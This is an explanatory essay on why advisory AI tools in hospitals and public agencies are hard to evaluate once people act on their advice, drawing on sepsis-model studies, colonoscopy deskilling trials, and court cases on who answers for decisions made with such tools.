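After a year of using its deterioration score, the hypothetical hospital has far more cases than any trial could include, and it can compare thousands of scores with what happened to the patients. But doctors saw those scores and acted on them, so the outcomes partly reflect the advice. The same comparison was sound during silent running, but it can now make the tool look better or worse than it is.

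### Successful warnings that look false

Suppose the score flags 200 of 1,000 surgical patients, and 100 of the 200 would deteriorate if nobody acted on the alerts. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, would then be 100 ÷ 200 = 50%. But doctors act on the alerts, and early treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 100. The records show that only 40 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorated, so measured precision is 40 ÷ 200 = 20%.

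Measured sensitivity falls too. If another 25 patients deteriorate without an alert, the score's true sensitivity is 80% (100 of 125 patients at risk), but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 62% (40 of 65).

A much worse tool could produce the same records. If only 40 of the flagged patients had been in danger, and treatment helped none of them, precision would also be 20%. A manager who saw that figure might switch the score off, which would be reasonable if the tool were bad but would harm patients if it were good.

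Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), using a published model that runs on hospital records. As the simulated clinicians treated more of the flagged patients, and treated them more successfully, the model's measured performance dropped sharply although its predictions stayed the same. In a second set of simulations, measured precision differed from its true value by about 65% once the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points. The size of the error depends on their assumptions, but its direction follows from the arithmetic.

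Retraining can turn this measurement problem into a clinical one. In the hospital's new records, patients like the 60 usually do well because they receive treatment. If developers retrained the score on those records, the next version would give such patients lower scores, and their doctors would lose the warning.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

A harmful prediction can look accurate because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating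 the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

An invented example shows why the centre might not notice the harm. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treated everyone, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survived six months. Under the new policy 60 and 20 survive, so 20 more patients die within six months. Yet the model scores better on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

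van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting. Patients fall into two groups, doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and they now follow the model's threshold exactly. In that setting, a change in AUC means nothing until one knows what doctors did before and whom they now treat.

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
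|---|---|---|---|
| Treated nobody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated everybody | Only patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everybody | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The deterioration score resembles the case in the first row, so a fall in its AUC could be good news. The cancer centre is in the last row. Real doctors follow advice only some of the time, which would probably weaken these effects.

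Checking calibration (whether predicted risks match observed ones) would alert the centre that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But correcting the prediction to 20% would make the decision not to treat these patients look even more justified. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for decisions, since its use can't have changed anyone's outcome.

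They don't document a real case of harm, but they point to prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score. Doctors use these scores to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment they expect to be futile. A hospital using such a score can't confirm that the treatment is futile by observing that untreated patients die.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The invented benefits office sees only some outcomes, like the bail courts, which never learn how a detained defendant would have behaved. The office learns whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. If 6 of the 20 claims it investigates each week turn out to be fraudulent, it still doesn't know how many of the other 380 are. If 5% of those were fraudulent, it would be missing 19 a week, about three times as many as it finds. If developers then retrained the ranking on completed investigations, the training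 data would come from the kinds of claim it already ranked highly.

Medical records have gaps of this sort too. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) identified sepsis using the standard Sepsis-3 definition. As they applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if there are signs of organ failure and clinicians have ordered a body-fluid culture and given antibiotics. Someone with sepsis whom nobody treated therefore counts as not having it, and if the software also missed that patient, the analysis counts the lack of an alert as correct.

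#### Diagnoses prompted by the tool

The same definition allows an alert to create the evidence that confirms it. If the software raises a sepsis alert for a patient whose kidneys are failing because of blood loss, the doctor may order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. The patient then meets the definition, and the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have changed when and how often clinicians placed orders, which could have inflated the software's measured accuracy. They think the problem was limited because the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level and the hospitals had already been using alerts from an older version of the software.

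A different concern is that the old alerts may have influenced the new version. Each hospital adjusted the new version to its own past records before switching it on. If those records date from years when the old alerts were active, the new version learned partly from diagnoses that the old one had prompted.

A tool looks better than it is when its advice prompts the diagnoses it predicted, and worse than it is when its advice helps staff prevent a deterioration it predicted. Both can happen on the same ward, and a hospital has no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

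### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Hospitals don't have to wait for outcomes to measure how often doctors accept a tool's advice, so it is tempting to use this agreement rate as a substitute for outcomes. The next table compares two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 970 | 800 |
| Right recommendations that doctors reject | 5 | 24 |
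| Wrong recommendations that doctors reject | 25 | 6 |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 218 |

Two hospitals can have the same agreement rate for different reasons. Hospital A has a good tool and doctors who catch most of its mistakes. Hospital B has a mediocre tool, and its doctors reject 3% of the advice more or less at random.

A fairly small audit could tell the two hospitals apart. Each hospital picks 100 accepted recommendations at random and asks clinicians who can't see the advice to judge the cases afresh. If they judge accurately, they will find on average fewer than one error in hospital A and 20 in hospital B. Following up the 30 rejections in each hospital would also help, since 25 were justified in A and only 6 in B. The reviewers need reliable information and can't recover a breathing rate that nobody counted, so some of the audited cases should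 include a fresh examination at the bedside.

Doctors could also give a first answer before seeing the advice in a few cases a week, as in the tests before release. This would separate agreement caused by the tool from agreement that would have occurred anyway.

A change in the agreement rate is just as ambiguous. Doctors may agree more often because the software has improved or because they have stopped checking it. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that a system can look successful because work gets faster while its users become less vigilant. He says, without giving figures, that people in his own experiments who had received direct answers came to rely on them and later missed even obvious errors. Sánchez proposes tracking both how often clinicians reject advice and how well they perform without it,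 but says this still needs testing.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes when independent researchers evaluated it, and it is the best-known example of a tool whose accuracy depended on how researchers used the patient record.

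The 2021 external validation covered 38,455 hospitalisations. The model had an AUC of 0.63, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Epic's own analysis had been more favourable. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

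#### Predictions made before clinicians had acted

A later study examined whether the model flagged sepsis before or after doctors suspected it. Doctors often suspect sepsis and begin tests or treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria. The first version of the model included antibiotics among its inputs, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. A score that reflects what the doctor already suspects will look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

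In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the sepsis prediction model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
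|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Under the strictest test, the flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as patients chosen at random. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four items before the patient met the criteria, so the distinction affects most sepsis cases.

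The 0.47 comes from one hospital and may slightly underrate the model. The model has fewer test results to use when it makes early predictions, and a doctor who orders a lactate test doesn't always suspect sepsis. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefited patients. The low score and the benefit could both be real, since an alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment.

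#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. When the new version flagged a patient correctly, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians, depending on the site.

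The improvement over the 2021 and 2024 findings is substantial, though probably smaller than measured. During the study, clinicians saw the new version's alerts while the old version ran silently. If the alerts prompted some of the diagnoses, the comparison favoured the new version.

False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The study left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the software can't score them reliably. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases. The study also didn't examine whether patients fared better.

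The Sepsis-3 definition may limit how useful any model trained to predict it can be. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that predicts when a patient will meet it is therefore predicting a time by which many doctors would already want to have acted.

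### Whether users lose their skill

A tool can change its users as well as the data. If doctors who work with a tool become worse at working without it, they also become less able to catch its mistakes.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centres introduced detection software, and the researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for other differences.

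A fall of that size could matter to patients, but the study was not randomised, so the patients who had unaided procedures in the second period may have been at lower risk, or something else may have changed between the periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors adapted.

A Norwegian trial has since reported a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

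| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary. This would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw a tool, but not one that expects its doctors to catch the tool's errors while using it every day.

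The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. As a group, they had also gained well over a year's experience by then, which could have hidden a decline. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, although this kind of software mostly helps doctors find small growths.

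Other studies suggest that skill is not simply lost. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady over the three years after the software arrived, and improved among those who were already good at it. The doctors might have improved over that time anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. On the present evidence, a hospital should treat loss of skill as a possibility to check for, not as an established effect.

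A loss of skill would also distort estimates of how much the tool helps. Suppose doctors using the software find adenomas in 30% of patients. That is 1.6 points above the Polish doctors' earlier unaided rate of 28.4%, but 7.6 points above their later unaided rate of 22.4%. Most of the 7.6-point gain would only make up for a decline that the software had caused.

### Remedies and their costs

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. A plan that only compares predictions with recorded outcomes would have the problems above. Tracking patients' overall health doesn't solve them. Ansari and colleagues note that even with a good model, outcomes may not improve if doctors distrust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

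#### Hiding the advice at random

The most reliable remedy is to hide the tool's alerts for a random selection of patients. Nobody can act on an alert they don't see, so evaluators can measure the tool's true precision on those patients. Comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients also shows whether the alerts help.

Withholding alerts can seriously harm patients. In the worked example, treatment prompted by alerts prevents deterioration in 60 of every 200 flagged patients. To estimate a precision of 50% to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would need to withhold about 96 alerts, and about 29 patients would deteriorate whom treatment would have protected. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding becomes ethically harder once staff treat a tool as part of normal care. Wong and colleagues couldn't run both versions of the sepsis model silently because the hospitals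 depended on them.

Withholding the alerts is easier to justify at the start, when nobody knows whether they help. A hospital could turn on the score one ward at a time, in random order, and learn a good deal before anyone relied on it.

The benefits office could use a milder version. If it devoted two of its 20 weekly investigations to claims chosen at random from those it would otherwise leave alone, it would examine 104 of these claims a year. With a fraud rate of 5%, it would expect to find about five fraudulent ones. To learn this, it would give up a tenth of its targeted investigations and delay payment to about a hundred people, most of them honest.

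#### Using data from before release

A hospital that ran the score without showing it to staff knows how many patients deteriorated without alerts to prompt treatment. In the worked example, this was 125 in 1,000. After release, 25 patients without alerts still deteriorate, so 125 − 25 = 100 of the flagged patients would have deteriorated without the alerts. With 200 alerts, the true precision is 100/200, or 50%.

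This calculation takes almost no effort, but it works only if nothing else has changed. If the hospital began admitting healthier patients, so that only 95 in 1,000 would now deteriorate without the score, true precision would be (95 − 25) ÷ 200 = 35%. The calculation would still give 50%, because it uses the old total.

#### Adjusting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. If 150 more patients in 1,000 receive early treatment than before release, and treatment is estimated to prevent deterioration in 40% of them, the alerts prevented an estimated 60 deteriorations. Adding those to the 40 recorded among flagged patients gives 100 out of 200 again, or 50%. If treatment actually prevents deterioration in only 30% of them, the correct figure is 42.5%, so the method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's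 effect.

That estimate is hard to get from records, because doctors treat the patients who worry them and don't write down every reason. It requires detailed data and statisticians, who must make the untestable assumption that they have accounted for everything that affects both treatment and outcome. Adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't replace the estimate, and can make the distortion worse.

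The method recovered the true figures in simulations, but Ansari and colleagues haven't yet shown that it does so in a hospital. It handles one prediction per patient, whereas the deterioration score updates repeatedly. It also assumes that a tool affects patients only through its alerts. The doctor who didn't count the breaths of the man with sepsis was responding to the absence of an alert, and the method wouldn't adjust for any harm done that way. The calculation from pre-release data depends on the same assumption.

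#### Periodic cases without the tool

A hospital can check whether doctors are losing skill by having them do some of their work unaided. Choosing those cases at random and comparing the results with a baseline from before the tool's release avoids some of the doubts about the Polish study. Working unaided may also help doctors stay in practice, although none of these studies tested that.

Patients who have a colonoscopy without the tool lose whatever benefit it provides. A hospital would need roughly 800 of these unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. A department could do that many over time, but an individual doctor's results would be mostly noise.

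A safer option in radiology is to mix old scans with known outcomes into an ordinary reading session. This puts no patient at risk, and the hospital can include cancers that the software misses. The test takes up radiologists' time, though, and a radiologist who recognises a test scan may look harder than usual. Hospitals can't test ward doctors this way, because a written record can't show how ill a patient looks.

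## Who answers for a decision made with a tool's advice

The discretion argument assumes that the user answers for the result. Anyone harmed then has a person to hold responsible, but the user may have to answer for errors she had no practical way of catching, while the company that built the tool and the organisation that bought it answer for very little. Courts have decided few cases about advisory tools. In two American ones, the outcome depended heavily on what people had done with the software's output.

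### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

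Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the court that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges also may not treat the scores as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who considers the scores must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

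The Supreme Court upheld the use of the score because the judge had exercised his own discretion. At a later hearing he said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Loomis had also objected that COMPAS describes groups of offenders, not individuals. Bradley answered that the state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases, and that judges would exercise discretion too.

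The court relied on the discretion argument with little support for its premises. The only evidence that the judge had formed an independent view was his own account, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence. He may have been right, but someone who has seen a score may not know what he would have thought without it, especially if the score matched his own view. A defence expert testified that the court didn't even know which state's population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, which would make a wrong score hard to detect. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The 10% figure doesn't show that staff can detect wrong scores either, since they could disagree with one score in ten and be mistaken about which scores were wrong.

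The result was still defensible on the facts. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The reasoning is much weaker in a borderline case, where a judge could honestly list three other factors and still have sent someone to prison because of the score.

The court also required every presentence report containing a COMPAS score to carry written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular people, that some studies question whether they rate minority offenders too high, that nobody has validated them for Wisconsin, and that the tool wasn't developed for sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence even though the judge who imposed it hadn't seen these warnings. Warnings may make judges more sceptical of COMPAS in general, but they don't help them identify which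 scores are wrong. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes risk scores as a possible solution to judges' anxiety about predicting reoffending. A judge who is glad of the help has some reason not to examine the scores closely.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the American government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, to scholars and institutions. Two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting department, ran the process. One of them, Justin Fox, took the grants that NEH staff hadn't linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters and didn't define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial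 house in Albany, because the project would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets from which DOGE chose the grants to cancel.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry on the case, she issued the judgment on 7 May 2026 and permanently barred the government from giving the cancellations any effect.

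The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called ChatGPT's output an intermediary step, but the government couldn't identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) quotes McMahon's conclusion that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes", and argues that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output.

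McMahon didn't have to decide who answers when a lawful and well-tested tool misleads a careful user, because DOGE's criterion was itself unlawful. The cancellations would have been unconstitutional even if officials had read every application and applied the criterion perfectly. Other courts needn't follow her ruling, because it came from a trial court.

In both cases the court treated the decision as the user's own. One upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge said he would have imposed it anyway, and the other overturned the grant cancellations partly because nobody at DOGE could show an independent judgement. Bradley relied on the sentencing judge's description of his own reasoning, while McMahon had the prompts, the answers and the final lists. Where those documents clearly contradicted officials' testimony about who had made the decisions, she relied on the documents.

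The grant case also had a signatory with no control over the decision. The cancellation letters went out in the name of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. He wrote to Fox that some of them identified no DEI component and that those projects should continue, but DOGE overruled him. DOGE staff then typed his signature. McMahon could tell that the decision wasn't his because the emails survived. With fewer records, McDonald might have appeared to have reviewed and accepted the advice.

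### The duty to find out whether a tool works

English public law offers a way to hold an authority responsible without first proving that its tool made a mistake. It comes from a 1976 dispute in Tameside, where a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, instead of replacing them with comprehensives as planned. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to return to the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not, because he never established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

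Huq argues that this duty to inquire applies to officials who act on an AI system's recommendation, and that it covers the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more an authority relies on the system, the more it needs to know. On this view, a benefits office that takes 18 of its 20 weekly investigations from the software's top 20 should know how often those claims turn out to be fraudulent and how its staff measured this. An office that used the software only to sort its post would need to know much less.

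Courts give authorities wide discretion over how much information to gather, which makes it hard for claimants to succeed. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a system's reliability may be so central to a decision that it would be irrational to decide without knowing it. Courts could adopt Huq's approach without changing the law, but a claimant would still have to prove irrationality, often without access to the test results that would help her.

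A 2020 case about facial recognition suggests that courts may expect a public body to check a tool for bias even when a person reviews its output. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't accept the manufacturer's refusal to disclose details of its training data as an excuse. It also didn't matter that an officer checked each match before anyone was stopped, because people also make mistakes in identifying faces and the duty concerned what the force had to find out beforehand.

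Bridges won under equality law, not under *Tameside*, so the case doesn't establish Huq's argument. But it sensibly puts the responsibility on the employer, because a caseworker or constable can't test software on thousands of people. The employer can do that, or can refuse to buy a product whose maker won't share test results.

### Users who absorb the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest person often takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which does the reverse by absorbing the impact of a crash to protect the driver.

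A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why it can be hard to say whether blaming the operator is unfair. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was at fault because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had contributed by disabling the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and by cutting its test crews from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver was the only person to face criminal charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

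Lawton and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about medicine, warning that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. As Ryan, Porter and colleagues summarise it in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a clinician might let a recommendation influence her unduly or might ignore it, and in either case she could have to answer for the software's output. She didn't create that output and may not understand the system well enough to prevent the harm. The argument is about how the law could work and doesn't establish how often clinicians have taken the blame.

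The obvious reply is that professionals have always had to answer for their tools, as a surgeon does for a scalpel. McMahon compared the government's excuse with the excuses available to lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. In the best-known example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023, and few people thought the fine unfair.

That reply is convincing for the lawyers because they chose to use ChatGPT and could have looked up each case in a few minutes. The doctor on the hypothetical ward didn't choose the deterioration score and can't turn it off or test it. Responsibility for the man with sepsis is spread more widely, as shown in the table, which is based on the assumption that the maker designed the screen and the hospital chose the threshold.

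| Who | What they contributed | What they could have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Copied the old breathing rate into the record | Counted the man's breaths |
| Maker | Designed a screen that hides low but rising scores | Displayed the trend, and marked repeated readings as unconfirmed |
| Hospital | Set the threshold at 60 and gave one doctor thirty patients | Tested the score with its own staff and workload before relying on it |
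| Doctor | Wrote "stable, continue" without counting his breaths | Examined him more fully |

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, some escape blame they deserve and others take too much. Ryan and colleagues suggest separating several meanings of "responsible". All four helped cause what happened, and each also had duties that came with a role. Legal liability is a further question, and so is moral responsibility, which they understand as being answerable to others who can fairly ask you to justify what you did. Whether an answerable person is also blameworthy depends on the justification they give.

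It is fair to ask why the doctor didn't count the man's breaths. If she replies that she had thirty patients and a screen that gave her no reason to worry about this one, the next person to question is whoever decided on the staffing and the screen. The argument that professionals must answer for the tools they choose therefore counts more against the hospital than against her.

Blame and the duty to pay compensation can also fall on different parties. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so in many health systems the hospital or its insurer would pay the man's compensation. The doctor would still face the complaint and possibly an inquiry by her professional regulator, which could cost her her licence.

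In public agencies, the user's presence can protect the institution too. Green, whose criticism of human oversight policies Wilson and colleagues cite, argues that these policies let agencies avoid accountability for harm. The humanities case is a counterexample, since the agency tried to blame the software and failed. But an agency would find it much easier to argue that a careless official was to blame.

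### Blamed for following and for refusing

A doctor can be blamed for following wrong advice from software or for rejecting correct advice. In the second case, the patient's lawyer will point out that the software warned the doctor. Researchers have tested how the public judges such cases by asking people to act as jurors.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist missed the problem in every version, but the AI's finding varied.

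| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when the AI missed it too | Sided with the patient when the AI had found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist had used no AI, about 56% of participants sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 65% over the cancer. An AI that also missed the problem therefore gave the radiologist little protection, while one that found it made her position considerably worse. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI's positive findings were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. It made no clear difference in the cancer case.

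*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) also tested cases in which the patient came to harm. About 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation on drug treatment. If the AI had recommended standard care, they judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting it. If it had recommended something unusual, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave the doctor no similar protection. A doctor who gave standard care could therefore be judged less favourably if the AI had recommended something else.

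Participants in both experiments read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many claims settle without a jury. The direction of the results is still plausible, and doctors may act on what they expect a jury to think even if that expectation is wrong.

This could affect a radiologist's decisions. Suppose that over several years she sees 100 flagged brain scans and is 95% sure each flag is wrong. If she dismisses them all, she can expect to miss five bleeds. If all five patients sued and juries decided as the participants did, she would lose an average of 3.6 cases, compared with 2.8 if she had never had the software. Ordering another test for all 100 patients would protect her completely.

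More testing might be good for the patients here, since a missed bleed can kill and another scan does little harm. The same pressure is more worrying where agreeing with the tool can itself cause harm, as when a social worker investigates a family or a doctor starts a dangerous drug. The law also gives the radiologist a strong reason to take a flag seriously but no additional reason to look harder at a scan the software has passed, which is where omission errors occur.

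Malpractice law could also push doctors to ignore useful advice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued that the law protects doctors who provide the usual standard of care, so the safest way to use AI is to confirm what they already intended to do. Software used this way would rarely correct doctors' mistakes. Doctors may also face pressure from an employer that demands explanations only when they disagree with the software.

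### What the maker owes

Under the learned-intermediary doctrine in the United States, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn patients about risks by warning their doctor. The doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment, so courts consider her the right person to receive the warning. This is the same discretion argument, but here it protects the maker from a lawsuit instead of from a regulator.

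Courts developed the doctrine for drugs and have rarely had to apply it to advisory software, but a software maker could use it too. A maker that has met criterion 4 of the FDA exemption, on independent review, could argue that it gave the doctor everything she needed to reject the error.

The defence applies only if the warning is adequate, and a general statement that the software may be wrong is little use to a doctor if the maker knows that it misses most cases of sepsis. The defence also covers only failures to warn, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective. And under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a maker should warn patients directly if it knows or should know that professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Lawyers wrote that exception with mass vaccinations in mind, where no doctor assesses each patient.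 A lawyer could try to extend it to a ward where one doctor has thirty patients, citing the research on automation bias as evidence of what the maker should have known.

Another difficulty in suing the maker of advisory software is that American courts have often treated software as a service or as information instead of a product, in which case the patient has to prove negligence. But the makers of exempt tools lack one defence. Since a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, the FDA's most demanding form of approval has blocked many state-law claims about a device, and these makers can't rely on it because their tools never needed approval.

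Contracts can move liability away from the maker as well. Koppel and Kreda (2009) examined how sellers of health software used "hold harmless" clauses, which shift liability to hospitals and clinicians even when they have followed the seller's instructions. The sellers argued that software companies don't practise medicine, so clinicians should spot the software's errors. An injured patient can still sue the maker under such a clause, but the hospital may have to pay.

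#### The European directive on defective products

European law is about to become much less favourable to makers. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It was never entirely clear whether the 1985 directive it replaces covers standalone software.

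An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account how they can reasonably be expected to use it. The man with sepsis could argue that nurses in a hurry often copy readings forward, and that software for wards should allow for this. The maker would answer that its score was correct for the data it received.

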